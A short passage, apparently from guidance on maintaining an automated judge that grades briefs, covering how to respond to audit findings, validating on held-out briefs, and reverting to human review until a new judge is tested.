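| An audit finds too many bad passes | Find the faults, revise the rubric or replace the judge, then test on new held-out briefs |
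| An audit finds a fault that no criterion covers | Add a criterion, then test on new held-out briefs |

Existing human grades are enough to check a new judge only if the team tries one or two candidates. If it tests ten and keeps the best, it needs fresh briefs to confirm the result.

Until the new test is finished, people should go back to reading the affected briefs. If only the briefs on drug trials are new, the judge can keep accepting the others.
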